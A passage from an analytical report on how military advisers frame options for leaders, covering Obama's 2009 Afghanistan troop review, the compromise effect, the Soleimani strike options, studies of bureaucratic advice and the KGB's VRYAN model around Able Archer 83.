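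In the first two versions, the generals' preferred number was in the middle. ABC News wrote that McChrystal surely understood that the highest figure could not win approval and that an overstretched military could not supply it. Mullen and Petraeus designed a war game to compare sending 40,000 troops with sending 20,000, but other military advisers urged the National Security Council to stay away because they thought the result was already decided.

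Obama told the Joint Chiefs, "I have one option that was framed as three options," and he made much the same complaint on 11 November, at the eighth meeting of the review. *Military thwarted president seeking choice in Afghanistan* (Woodward, 2010) reports that he had spent two months asking for choices that would limit American involvement and provide a way out, and that he later said the military was "really cooking this thing in the direction they wanted". He objected to more than the unrealistic top figure. All four options reported on 11 November kept some counterinsurgency, so he could choose how many troops to send but had much less choice about what they would do.

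By then a leak had made a low number harder to choose. Woodward obtained 66 pages of McChrystal's assessment, and the Washington Post put them on its website. Time magazine later wrote that this left Obama "between a rock and a hard place" and that he approved nearly everything McChrystal wanted. Anyone could now read the commander's warning of defeat, and if Obama chose a low number, he would have to explain why he was overruling him. This does not prove that officers leaked the report to pressure Obama. McChrystal had restricted the troop calculations to a few hand-picked planners because he feared that a leak would look like an attempt to do so.

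Robert Gates, the defence secretary, proposed a compromise of 30,000 troops, plus 4,500 support troops and leeway of 10 per cent. Obama pointed out that this would probably take the total above 36,000. He authorised 30,000, and the other main term was that withdrawals would begin in July 2011 (Sapolsky, *Obama's War*, 2010). Defence officials kept asking to clarify or renegotiate parts of his decision, so Obama spent a day dictating a five-page order. Davidson and colleagues call that level of detail almost unheard of in modern presidential directives.

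### The compromise effect

Researchers who study choice have found that an option often becomes more popular when adding a more extreme one makes it the middle option. They call this the compromise effect. It can occur even if hardly anyone picks the extreme option.

A small example with invented scores shows one way it could work. Suppose a small deployment scores 2 out of 10 for effectiveness and 8 for cheapness, a medium one scores 5 and 5, and a large one scores 8 and 2. A leader compares each option with every other on the list, and counts each disadvantage twice as heavily as an advantage of the same size. Against the medium deployment, the small one is 3 points better on cheapness and 3 points worse on effectiveness, so it gets 3 − 6 = −3. The medium deployment also gets −3, and the two are tied. Adding the large deployment breaks the tie:

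| Deployment | Total with two options | Total with three options |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −3 | −9 |
| Medium | −3 | −6 |
| Large | not offered | −9 |

The medium deployment scores highest because it is never far behind the other options on any criterion. If the leader weighed advantages and disadvantages equally, every option's total would be zero and the extra option would make no difference.

Simonson and Tversky proposed this explanation in *Choice in Context* (1992) and tested the effect with real products from a shop catalogue. They asked 106 students to choose between a Minolta camera at $170 and a better one at $240, and the students split evenly. Another 115 students chose among the same two cameras and a third at $470. Of these, 22 per cent took the cheapest, 57 per cent the middle one and 21 per cent the most expensive. The cheapest camera lost the most share, although the new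 camera was more like the $240 model and would be expected to draw buyers mainly from it. To check whether the longer list had simply taught people what cameras cost, Simonson and Tversky showed a new group five cameras before anyone chose, and the effect remained.

The choices in that experiment were hypothetical, but Herne (1999) found that the effect persisted when people chose between gambles for real money. Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt combined 83 comparisons from 13 studies in *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (2011). On average the middle option gained, and students behaved much like other people, but the size of the effect depended heavily on how researchers set up the choice. Troop numbers are perhaps most like drink sizes, and Sharpe, Staelin and Huber found that people bought larger soft drinks when a shop added a bigger size or dropped the smallest. Presidents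 also have to defend their decisions in public, and in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), Simonson found a stronger effect among people who expected to justify their choice to others. But all of this evidence comes from consumers and experimental volunteers, who, unlike presidents, did not have generals and intelligence officers arguing with them.

The effect also has limits. When Simonson and Tversky offered only a cheap cassette player and an expensive one, people split almost evenly. When they added a mid-priced player, 9 per cent chose the cheapest and 43 per cent the most expensive. People avoided the lowest quality but not the highest price, possibly because quality was the goal and money only the means. Longer lists can also weaken the preference for middle options. In nine studies with 9,671 participants, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that people picked more extreme options from larger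 sets, because an extreme option looks less extreme when others are near it. An AI decision-support system that produces ten courses of action where a staff once produced three could therefore shift choices towards the extremes, even if nobody intended it.

People tend to choose the middle option, so a list of 20,000, 40,000 and 85,000 troops should favour 40,000. Obama saw this, objected and chose 30,000. That number lies between the two lower options, so it could still be read as evidence of the effect. This one decision can't show whether the list influenced him, because nobody knows what he would have chosen if 85,000 had never appeared. The leak, the generals' united support for 40,000 and Gates's search for a deal could each explain the outcome without the effect.

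### The option to kill Soleimani

On 27 December 2019 about 30 rockets hit an Iraqi base near Kirkuk and killed an American contractor. The United States blamed Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia backed by Iran. A New York Times report, republished as Firstpost's *Qassem Soleimani death amid escalating tensions over US embassy attack*, describes the options that officials gave Trump the next day. They included strikes on the militia, on Iranian ships and on Iranian missile facilities. The Pentagon also "tacked on" the option of killing General Qassem Soleimani, who ran the Iranian force responsible for operations abroad, mainly to make the other options seem reasonable. According to the report, Pentagon officials had often done this since 2001. Trump chose the militia strikes. Days later, angered by television pictures of a crowd storming the American embassy in Baghdad, he chose to kill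 Soleimani, which stunned top Pentagon officials. An American drone killed Soleimani near Baghdad airport on 3 January 2020.

The Day's *National security advisers didn't expect Trump to order attack on Soleimani* (2020) also reports that the advisers were surprised, citing one senior official. In its account, Soleimani's name was on a slide of possible next steps at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida resort, after the militia strikes but before the attack on the embassy.

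Mark Esper, the defence secretary, denied that the option was padding. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon vigorously defends Trump's decision to kill top Iranian general* quotes him as saying on 6 January, "We didn't put any option on the table that we didn't believe in." A spokeswoman for General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that some of the characterisations in the Times report were false but did not say which. Esper could hardly have admitted offering the president a decoy, especially after the president had ordered it. The unnamed officials, for their part, may have wanted to distance themselves from a strike that looked likely to start a war.

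Other evidence suggests that the option was more than a decoy. *Trump authorized Soleimani's killing 7 months ago, with conditions* (Lee, Kube and De Luce, 2020) cites five current and former officials who said that Trump had approved the idea in June 2019, provided that Iran's aggression killed an American and that he signed off on the final operation. John Bolton, then national security adviser, and Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, had urged him to. By this account, the killing was on the December list because the president's condition had been met, and Esper made clear that he favoured it. Al-Monitor's *Pentagon pushed back internally on strike against Iranian military leader* (2020) reports that Pentagon officials were split.

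General Kenneth McKenzie, who then led Central Command, gives his account in *I Carried Out the Strike That Killed Soleimani* (2024), an essay adapted from his memoir and reprinted by Middle East Transparent. He began asking for a workable plan to strike Soleimani when he took command in March 2019, and by late autumn his staff had plans for Syria and Iraq. On 28 December he sent Esper a list of recommended targets that included Soleimani, although he preferred to hit the militia's supply sites first. He also wrote a paper on the risks of killing Soleimani but did not advise against it. When Milley called on 29 December with Trump's order, McKenzie froze briefly and asked him to repeat it. He told Schifrin and Sagalyn, in *Former CENTCOM head's new book reflects on leading most active command* (2024), that he had recommended the strike.

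McKenzie's dates conflict with the Times account because they put the order two days before the crowd stormed the embassy. The Times also says Trump authorised the strike at about 5 p.m. Washington time on 2 January, when by McKenzie's timings the missiles had already hit. The newspaper's claim about the decoy may still be partly right. A regional headquarters can spend months on a serious plan, but the president sees only a slide, and someone in the Pentagon can put the plan on that slide to make the next option look moderate.

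McKenzie's account also contains a clearer case of padding. He forwarded three more options that he did not recommend: a strike on an Iranian commander in Yemen, an attack on an Iranian ship in the Red Sea, and strikes on sites in southern Iran. Trump approved the first two. The strike in Yemen missed its target, and the attack on the ship never took place.

Trump's first decision, to strike the militia, is the one an adviser would want after adding an extreme option to make the others look moderate. His second, to kill Soleimani, is the opposite of what the compromise effect predicts. One reason may be that he and the planners ranked the options differently, and a decoy works only if the adviser knows how the leader ranks them. The planners saw killing Soleimani as extreme because of how Iran might respond. But Lee and colleagues report that military leaders also showed Trump casualty estimates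 for each option, and a late-night strike at the airport had the lowest, which made it the mildest choice on that measure. Aides also told the Times that he worried about looking weak. If he cared more about looking strong than about the risk, he may have behaved like the people who avoided the cheapest cassette player but did not mind the most expensive one.

### What counts as a real option

In *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?*, Friend, Karlin and Schulman (2020), who had all worked on such decisions in government, accept the reports that the option was a decoy. They call a list with one option too mild, one too extreme and one just right "deceptive and dangerous", because staff spend less time planning the options they expect the president to reject, and the president may not realise which ones those are. In their view, an option should reach the president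 only if it is lawful, proportionate, feasible, politically informed, in line with wider strategy and a real alternative. They argue that a normal review would have recommended against killing Soleimani, which two earlier administrations had also decided against.

Their remedy gives the reviewer more power. Lee and colleagues report that in June 2019 Trump had rejected killing Soleimani unless Iran killed an American. Once that had happened, a staff that quietly removed the option would have been exercising the agenda control that Obama complained about. Esper told reporters on 7 January that his duty was to narrow a wide range of options to those that fit the president's guidance, according to U.S. Central Command's *Press Briefing by Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper* (2020). That is a reasonable description of the job, but it leaves the president relying on Esper's reading of the guidance.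 Leaving an extreme option on the list with a frank account of its risks, as McKenzie tried to do, avoids the secrecy, but the president might still choose it.

Officers also complain that a general who must supply three plans, but believes only one will work, can either offer that one and look insubordinate or add two he doesn't believe in and mislead the president. Davidson and colleagues found that officers fear a stray remark in a meeting will be reported as military support for an idea, and then become an order. General Dempsey, a later chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that politicians are "hard-wired to ask for options first and then reverse-engineer objectives", while the military does the opposite. According to Davidson and colleagues, the argument about troop numbers in 2009 crowded out the argument about strategy, and some of the main strategy meetings took place with no military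 leaders present.

Davidson and colleagues trace the misunderstanding to training. Officers learn to finish a detailed plan and then deliver their "best military advice", which usually means one recommendation. Many still study Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State*, which holds that civilians should set the policy and leave the campaign to military professionals, and they remember Lyndon Johnson poring over bombing targets in Vietnam as an example to avoid. Senior civilians tend to come from law, universities and think tanks, where people reach decisions by arguing about them. A former Joint Staff planner compared the two groups to people reading the same book, with civilians asking questions after the first chapter and officers going straight to the chapters that bear on the conclusion and outlining them in detail. So when a president asks for more options to start a discussion,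 the officers think he is rejecting their finished work.

Gates's compromise, for example, included 4,500 extra "enablers", the logistics and support units that any long deployment needs. A junior planner would have included them automatically, but Obama had spent months bargaining over the total and took them for another attempt to raise it. "I'm done with this!" he said. The questioning infuriated Gates, and Davidson and colleagues report that he never came closer to quitting in his five years as defence secretary.

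Civilian leaders can also have too much control over military options. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Donald Rumsfeld, Bush's defence secretary, negotiated the existing war plan down from 385,000 troops to 145,000, with 130,000 in reserve. General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, said publicly that stabilising the country would take between 350,000 and 500,000 troops, and Rumsfeld publicly rejected the estimate. Software also played a small part. A computer program produced a list of the forces that the deployment would require, but Rumsfeld disliked the totals and told the planners to do without it.

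## What studies of advice to leaders have found

The fights over nuclear plans and troop numbers became well known because presidents disliked the options they received. These cases do not show how often advisers constrain leaders, because crises in which the president was content with the options attract less attention. Political scientists have looked for more systematic evidence in declassified documents, case studies and a data set covering 152 countries. Most of this evidence comes from the top of the chain of advice, in meetings with leaders and papers sent to them.

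### Allison, Krasner and the missiles in Cuba

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1969) explained the American blockade of Cuba in October 1962 in three ways. The first treats the government as one person choosing the best means to an end. The second treats it as a set of large organisations, each following its own routines. The third, the bureaucratic politics model, treats policy as the result of bargaining among officials whose views depend heavily on their jobs. Its best-known summary is "where you stand depends on where you sit", which Allison credited to the political scientist Don K. Price.

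The account based on routines is the most relevant to which options leaders are given. Allison argued that, in practice, leaders can choose only what organisations already know how to do. Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites alone, but the Air Force had in mind a much larger attack of at least 500 flights. American manuals also classed the missiles as mobile, and because they might be moved before the bombers arrived, the Air Force would not guarantee to destroy them all. By the end of the first week, Kennedy had chosen a blockade. In the second week, closer study showed that the Soviets would need six days to move and reassemble the missiles, and the small strike became a serious option again.

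This is an example of a technical label narrowing a president's choice without anyone intending it. But Allison described his three accounts as exercises in producing hypotheses and did not claim to have tested them.

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, replied that the president controls much of the bureaucracy said to constrain him. He appoints the heads of departments, can dismiss them and decides "who whispers" in his ear. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy relied on his brother Robert, whose job as attorney general gave him no claim to a part in it. Officials also did not reliably argue for their departments. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, at first wanted a diplomatic response to the missiles. In the debates of 1966 and 1967 over Vietnam, he favoured diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military. Krasner also objected on democratic grounds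 that, if the bureaucracy decides, voters have no reason to punish a president for a bad war.

Krasner argued that Kennedy himself set the most important limits on the options in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy ruled out doing nothing and making only a diplomatic protest, either of which another president might have accepted. He also had reasons to prefer a blockade even if the Air Force had been more confident in an air strike. A surprise attack would have looked like Pearl Harbor, and he could still order a strike if the blockade failed.

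Krasner conceded that some options never reach a president, but he blamed this on presidents who don't pay attention. The air strike doesn't fit that argument well, because Kennedy was giving the crisis nearly all his time and still had a misleading assessment of the strike, one of his main options, for the first week. Krasner also accepted that when time is short, a president may have to take the bureaucracy's options as they come. After these concessions, he and Allison disagreed mainly about whom to hold responsible, and less about what had happened.

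### What advisers told presidents in 61 crises

In 2022 the political scientist Robert Schub tested the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit" on a much larger body of evidence. He identified 61 occasions, from the Eisenhower through the Carter administrations, when a president and his advisers considered using force. He then collected memoranda to the president and records of meetings the president attended, mostly from the State Department's published series of historical documents. The collection has 382 documents and 176 speakers.

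Schub wanted to know whether each department talked about an adversary's military traits, such as the size and location of its forces, or its political ones. Political traits included divisions at home, the will to keep fighting, and whether a battlefield victory would produce the political result the United States wanted. He sorted 475 passages by hand, and a research assistant working separately agreed with him on 82 per cent of them. A computer program then learned from these passages which words were typical of each kind of trait.

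The program, a naive Bayes classifier, treats each word in a text as a separate piece of evidence and ignores word order. Suppose, using invented ratios, that "attack" is three times as common in military passages as in political ones, and that "government" is four times as common in political passages as in military ones. A text that uses each word once then leans political by four to three. The program combines the evidence from all the words in a text this way. In tests on passages held back from its training, it classified 88 per cent correctly.

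To measure uncertainty, Schub counted words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable" from a standard list of 96. He compared everything that officials from one department said in one crisis with what other departments said. The main results for the State Department, with 95 per cent margins of error where he gives them, were:

| Measure | Compared with | State Department's result |
|---|---|---|
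| Political content, scored from 0 to 1 | All other departments | At least 0.09 higher |
| Chance that the content was mainly political | All other departments | 22 percentage points higher (±16) |
| Uncertain words | All other departments | 12% more (±11) |
| Uncertain words | Pentagon, civilian and military | 18% more (±14) |
| Uncertain words, each on its own speciality | Pentagon, civilian and military | 38% more (±27) |

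The finding about political content is the firmer of the two. It is weaker in one version of the test, which labels content simply as political or military and compares all departments within the same crisis, but it is strong when the State Department is compared with the Pentagon alone. Pentagon officials gave mainly political content in 21 per cent of cases, and State Department officials did so at more than double that rate. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, defence officials compared air strikes with mining harbours, while State Department officials discussed how the Soviets would react and how North Korea might answer a diplomatic approach.

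The difference in uncertainty is small. About 5.6 per cent of the State Department's words were on the list, compared with 5.0 per cent for other departments, a difference of about six words in every thousand. The margin of error on the overall comparison is almost wide enough to include no difference.

Schub's explanation is that political facts, such as whether troops are loyal, are harder to observe than military ones, such as the number of tanks, which a spy plane can photograph. During the Dominican crisis of 1965, defence officials were sure that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the island, while a senior diplomat warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were "still uncertain". The gap in certainty between diplomats and defence officials almost disappeared on purely military subjects, which suggests that diplomats may be more cautious people but that this is not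 the main reason for the gap.

Military advice may sound more certain than political advice because forces are easier to count. A president who mistakes that certainty for better judgement about the whole crisis will neglect the political side. Schub points to George W. Bush, who sidelined the State Department before invading Iraq in 2003. Bush reportedly asked why the people of Basra weren't cheering when coalition troops arrived.

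Third, Schub compared how hawkish the advice was, which he judged by reading the documents because the same proposal can be aggressive in one crisis and mild in another. Civilian leaders at the Pentagon took the more aggressive position in 30 per cent of crises and the State Department did in 25 per cent. In the rest, their positions did not differ in substance. Individuals also changed sides. In 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, supported bombing Cambodia and the secretary of state, William Rogers, opposed it. Three years later Rogers accepted the use of heavy bombers against industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Laird opposed it.

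These figures count against the simple version of the bureaucratic politics model, but they don't prove that the two departments are equally hawkish. If the comparison includes all 61 crises, the departments disagreed in about 33, and the Pentagon was more aggressive in about 18 of those. That sample is too small to rule out the Pentagon being more aggressive in two-thirds of disagreements. Schub also left uniformed officers out of this comparison, because their combat experience and concern about costs can have opposing effects on their advice. The disputes over the SIOP and over troops for Afghanistan were mainly with officers, so his result provides little evidence about them.

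### Why leaders accept worse information

Rules about who may attend meetings and who sees whose reports partly determine whether a president hears from both diplomats and military officers. In *Bureaucracies at War*, Jost (2024) calls these rules "national security institutions" and divides them into three types.

| Type | How information moves | Typical error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Agencies reach the leader and can check one another's reports | Fewer errors than the other types | India in the crisis with Pakistan of 2001–02 |
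| Siloed | Agencies reach the leader but cannot check one another | The leader acts on a report that another agency could have corrected | Pakistan in the 1999 Kargil war |
| Fragmented | The leader keeps the agencies at a distance | The leader never hears what officials know | China in the 1969 border clash with the Soviet Union |

Jost coded these rules for 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 and compared them with the results of international crises. States have missed their goals in more than half of the crises they have started since the Second World War. States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely to start a crisis and then fail to achieve their main objectives.

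The case histories show that useful information inside a government can fail to reach its leader. In the early 1960s Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, set up military outposts on disputed land along the Chinese border and thought China was unlikely to retaliate. His defence advisers feared that Chinese deployments had made the outposts impossible to hold, and India lost the war that followed in 1962. Before the United States began its bombing campaign against North Vietnam, repeated war games forecast that escalation would not make the North stop supporting the insurgency in the South. President Lyndon Johnson's institutions were unusually fragmented for a stable democracy, and Jost argues that Johnson knew less about the likely results than earlier presidents had in their crises.

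Leaders keep such arrangements because officials who know enough to correct them in private can also embarrass them in public and, in some countries, overthrow them. Jost argues that leaders therefore choose integrated institutions only when they do not see the bureaucracy as a political threat. Leaders who feel threatened tend to choose fragmented institutions if their survival depends on domestic policy. If foreign dangers matter more to them, they tend to accept siloed institutions, which give them more information but carry some political risk.

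A leader's personality alone does not explain these choices. Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their institutions enough to move from one type to another, most of them years after taking office. Under Mao Zedong, China had integrated institutions in 1962, when it avoided serious misjudgements in a confrontation with the United States, but fragmented ones by 1969.

The statistical link is harder to interpret, because leaders chose their institutions for reasons that may also affect how they behave in a crisis. A ruler who fears a coup might shut out his generals and also start a conflict abroad to win support at home. He would then have fragmented institutions and a poor record even if better information would not have changed his mind. Comparing Mao in 1962 with Mao in 1969 removes differences between leaders, but his fears and his opponent had also changed. Even so, Jost's work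 changes the usual account of information asymmetry by showing that advisers sometimes know more than the leader because the leader has decided that hearing them is too risky.

### Presidents who had other experts

Jost's argument implies that a leader gains from competition between agencies. *Principals with Agency* (Friend and Weiner, *Texas National Security Review*, 2022) compares three areas of policy to examine whether American leaders use rival advice when they have it. On special operations forces, the military had almost all the expertise, and the Reagan and George W. Bush administrations came to accept the forces' own view of their purpose. On cyber operations and nuclear weapons, presidents could also draw on civilian agencies or outside experts, but the military's preferences still won in the end.

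The nuclear case is the best documented. Obama entered office wanting to reduce American reliance on nuclear weapons. During a policy review completed in 2010, he and his vice president, Joe Biden, leaned towards promising never to use them first, or declaring that their only purpose was to answer a nuclear attack. The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the general in charge of nuclear forces objected. Obama suggested a compromise that described deterring a nuclear attack as the weapons' "fundamental role".

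In November 2011 Obama ordered another review, partly to see how far he could cut the nuclear arsenal. His National Security Council staff remembered the options on Afghanistan, so this time they gave the military specific numbers of warheads and asked what each would mean for targeting. The Joint Staff was reluctant at first, but the analysis showed that the United States could cover every necessary target with fewer warheads than its treaty with Russia allowed. Senior officers said they would publicly support cuts only if Russia made them too. Almost two years after the review began, Obama decided against further reductions. The journalist Fred Kaplan, whom Friend and Weiner cite, reported that Obama feared losing the Joint Chiefs' support for his other plans.

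In the agenda-setter model, a credible rival offer ends the first adviser's advantage. By 2013 Obama had the option of a smaller arsenal, supported by the military's own analysis, but he turned it down. The model leaves out the political value of the officers' public approval. Asking for the consequences of a specific number improved the information Obama received, but it did not make the choice any easier politically.

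The last attempt, in 2016, is weaker evidence of deference to the military. Obama again considered a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but his secretaries of defence, energy and state all opposed it. Allies were worried too, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs played only a minor part in the key meeting. Obama may have been deferring more to his cabinet and allies than to his generals. Evidence from the cyber case is also limited, but because most of the debate over offensive operations remains secret.

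Friend and Weiner's cases show that a lack of other expertise can't be the whole explanation for deference to the military, but they do not prove that politics is the reason. Because Friend and Weiner studied only cases in which the military's view prevailed, they cannot say how often presidents overrule it. All three cases also concern policies that developed over months or years. A president with two days to decide has less time to find another expert, but might also care less about keeping the chiefs' goodwill.

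### The Gulf crisis of 1990–91

Researchers can trace a president's influence through each stage of the crisis that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War* (Monten and Bennett, 2010) uses this case because several theories should all explain it well. President George H. W. Bush gave the crisis close attention, while the armed services were competing for shares of a shrinking budget.

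Research on the 1990–91 Gulf crisis found that President George H. W. Bush dominated the largest decisions. He set the goal of reversing the invasion of Kuwait, when he could have settled for protecting Saudi Arabia, and he made major public commitments with little consultation. Competition for budgets and responsibilities faded during the crisis and returned afterwards. Bureaucratic politics explained how options took shape better than it explained the largest decisions, and each military service's traditions strongly influenced how it fought.

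These kinds of influence combined in the first days of the crisis. On 2 August General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led Central Command, presented two military options to the National Security Council: punitive air strikes from aircraft carriers, and an existing contingency plan that would send between 100,000 and 200,000 troops. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, reportedly thought this range too narrow and noticed that it came from two Army officers, Schwarzkopf and General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Cheney told his own military aides, an admiral and an Air Force colonel, to ask their services for more ideas, especially for immediate air strikes. Powell told the admiral to stop "freelancing" and work through Schwarzkopf. According to Bob Woodward, Cheney then told Powell privately that there could be no more "stalling".

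Cheney's complaint supports Allison on how options are formed. The ready-made plan was on the list because it already existed, and the chairman tried to keep control of any additions. But Bush widened his options, as Krasner would expect of an attentive president. He also had time, since the war did not begin until January 1991. This is one crisis, and parts of the story rest on journalists' reconstructions of private meetings. Still, it suggests that how options are formed should be studied separately from how the president chooses, because a president can dominate the final choice while other people decide most of what is on the list.

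### Options that left no record

The early stage of forming options is also the hardest to study. Schub's collection includes only what people wrote to the president or said in front of him. If a planner at a regional headquarters rejects a small raid as impractical and never mentions it, the raid won't appear in those 382 documents or in Schub's comparison of hawkishness. Diplomats and defence officials who discuss the same shortened list can seem to agree, or to disagree only mildly, because the list no longer includes the option that would have divided them. Schub also notes that censors mostly remove details of targets and secret sources, which affects his findings little but matters more to anyone trying to reconstruct a military option.

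Jost's data have a similar gap. They record the rules for giving advice and how crises ended, but not which options leaders saw.

Researchers may know that an option was missing without knowing why. Krasner pointed out that agencies take account of a president's values even when he is not watching them. A planner may drop an idea because the president would certainly reject it, which saves everyone time, or because the planner's own service dislikes it, which is agenda control. Either way, the option is missing from the archive. Interviews can sometimes explain the omission, as James Steinberg's recollections did for the missing plans against al-Qaeda, but only if someone noticed it at the time.

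A better test would compare planners' early drafts with the final briefing across many crises. AI planning software would make this easier if it logged the courses of action it discarded. Without such comparisons, the evidence probably overstates how much control leaders have, because officials are most likely to record the moment of choice, which is when presidents have the most control.

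## The Soviet computer model of the risk of nuclear attack

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet Union's main security and intelligence service, reportedly told the Politburo, the committee of Communist Party leaders that ran the country, that it could no longer assess the balance of power with the United States without a computer model. The Politburo approved one. The model was an early case of software informing the leaders of a nuclear state. Nothing public suggests that it used machine learning, so it was a forerunner of AI decision-support systems rather than an example of one.

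The fullest account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Board, an independent panel that advises the American president, had access to secret intelligence, and the government declassified much of its report in 2015. American intelligence received details of the model in 1987, but censors redacted their source, so outsiders cannot check them. Most of the evidence concerns KGB headquarters and its foreign stations, and the evidence about the Politburo is second-hand.

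### How the model scored Soviet power

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack if it ever became decisively stronger than the Soviet Union. The model was supposed to measure how close the United States was to that point. Military and economic specialists built a database of 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The Board never learned what the items were. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The program combined the data into one number for Soviet power, on a scale that fixed American power at 100.

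| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Board gives no scores for earlier years, though it says the KGB had at first hoped that technical progress would narrow the gap.

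A score like this depends heavily on the weights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Soviet military power is worth 70 on the American scale and the Soviet economy 30. The total is 50 if the two count equally, 60 if military power makes up three-quarters of it, and 40 if the economy does. At 60 the country counts as safe, and at 40 it counts as in danger. The score can also fall while Soviet strength stays the same. If American power grows by a quarter, a score of 50 drops to 40.

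It is also unclear why a low score should make an American attack more likely, since the main deterrent to a nuclear attack is the number of weapons that would survive it. Using American simulations, the Board estimated that after a surprise attack the Soviets could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed to meet their military objectives, but that is still about 1,500 warheads. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in September 1983 that the side under attack would always have enough weapons left to do "unacceptable damage". He was warning Washington in public, so he had reason to sound confident, but the Board's estimate supports his claim.

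The Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers and the method looked scientific. Others in the Soviet bloc distrusted such systems. The historian Simon Miles cites a 1985 memorandum by Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Zagladin noted that American warning computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet attacks, and he thought Soviet machines deserved the same suspicion.

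### Orders to look for an attack

In 1981 the KGB began a second effort, to detect preparations for an actual attack. Yuri Andropov, the KGB's chairman, told a conference that May that Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for war, and he made strategic military intelligence the service's top priority. Historians call the operation RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. The Board calls both the operation and the model VRYAN, adding a V for the Russian word for "surprise". Andropov gave a special institute until November to work out what officers should look for, although its staff asked for more time. Some officers abroad thought the haste produced poor instructions.

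The KGB shared its 40-page catalogue, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), with the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. According to Miles, the signs included unusually full car parks, officials suddenly leaving dinners at the same moment, large blood drives, museums evacuating their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock. The Board adds that officers in the United States had to watch the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings. Most of these things also happen in peacetime.

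In February 1983 KGB headquarters told its London station and others in NATO countries that an attack might follow seven to ten days after a preliminary decision to launch one. Officers had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new. None of the London officers working on the political side of RYAN believed an attack was near, and two told their chief that Moscow was mistaken, but the officers kept reporting. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later wrote that stations had to send alarming information "even if they themselves were skeptical of it".

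In March 1984 the London station read in a British newspaper about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. It sent the story to Moscow in a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for more than three years. It also reported a local blood donor campaign, because blood drives were on the list, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. Such reports usually reached Moscow without context or a named source. The Board describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which worried leaders asked for more reports, which worried them further.

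An example with invented numbers shows how harmless facts can have this effect. Suppose officers check ten unrelated signs, each of which appears 80 per cent of the time when an enemy is preparing an attack and 40 per cent of the time when it is not. In an ordinary fortnight they would find about four. Each sign they find doubles the odds of an attack, because 80 is twice 40. Each missing sign divides the odds by three, because a sign is absent 20 per cent of the time before an attack and 60 per cent of the time otherwise.

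An analyst who hears about all ten signs multiplies the odds of an attack by 16 for the four that appeared and divides them by 729 for the six that did not, so the odds fall by a factor of about 46. An analyst who hears only about the four that appeared raises the odds by a factor of 16. The fortnightly reports could have supplied some of the missing evidence, but the London office often failed to send them.

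Much of this detail about London probably comes from Gordievsky, who gave British intelligence a long account after he defected in 1985. He could see what his station sent and what Moscow praised, but he was less able to know how analysts in Moscow used the reports or whether the leadership believed them.

### How much of the system worked in 1983

The Board reports that the KGB put its computer model into service in 1979, but Miles argues that RYAN was still a research project in late 1983. East German records support Miles. In the Stasi's *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983), written a month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence says that work on RYAN continues but that nobody has yet made the central decisions.

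Ten months later, KGB experts briefed the East Germans in talks recorded in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984). The Wilson Center Digital Archive summarises the subject as a new system for early detection, built on "objective" indicators that would be hard to manipulate. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, later called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time". Stasi files described by Unredacted show that the KGB created 300 positions for RYAN and, in July 1984, a new division. According to Miles, who draws on a progress report by the Stasi (1986), the final list of 292 indicators was not ready until 1986.

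The two accounts may describe different programs. A model that compared national strength could have been running in 1979 while the KGB was still designing a system to combine signs of an imminent attack. If so, the Politburo might have received monthly scores in 1983, but no computer was yet producing warnings from signs such as blood drives and full car parks.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO staffs held Able Archer, an annual exercise to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The scenario began with a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. According to NATO's report on the exercise, published by Unredacted, permission for a second round of simulated nuclear strikes came on the afternoon of 10 November and the strikes followed the next morning. Relations were already very bad. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard,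 and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Soviet planners also expected any NATO surprise attack to start from a large exercise.

The Board found that the Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence missions during the exercise, significantly more than in earlier years. They stopped nearly all other military flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. They also moved nuclear weapons from storage to delivery units by helicopter and put some forces on 30 minutes' notice. The Board had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried but could not tell how worried they were. American intelligence saw no large-scale preparations for war.

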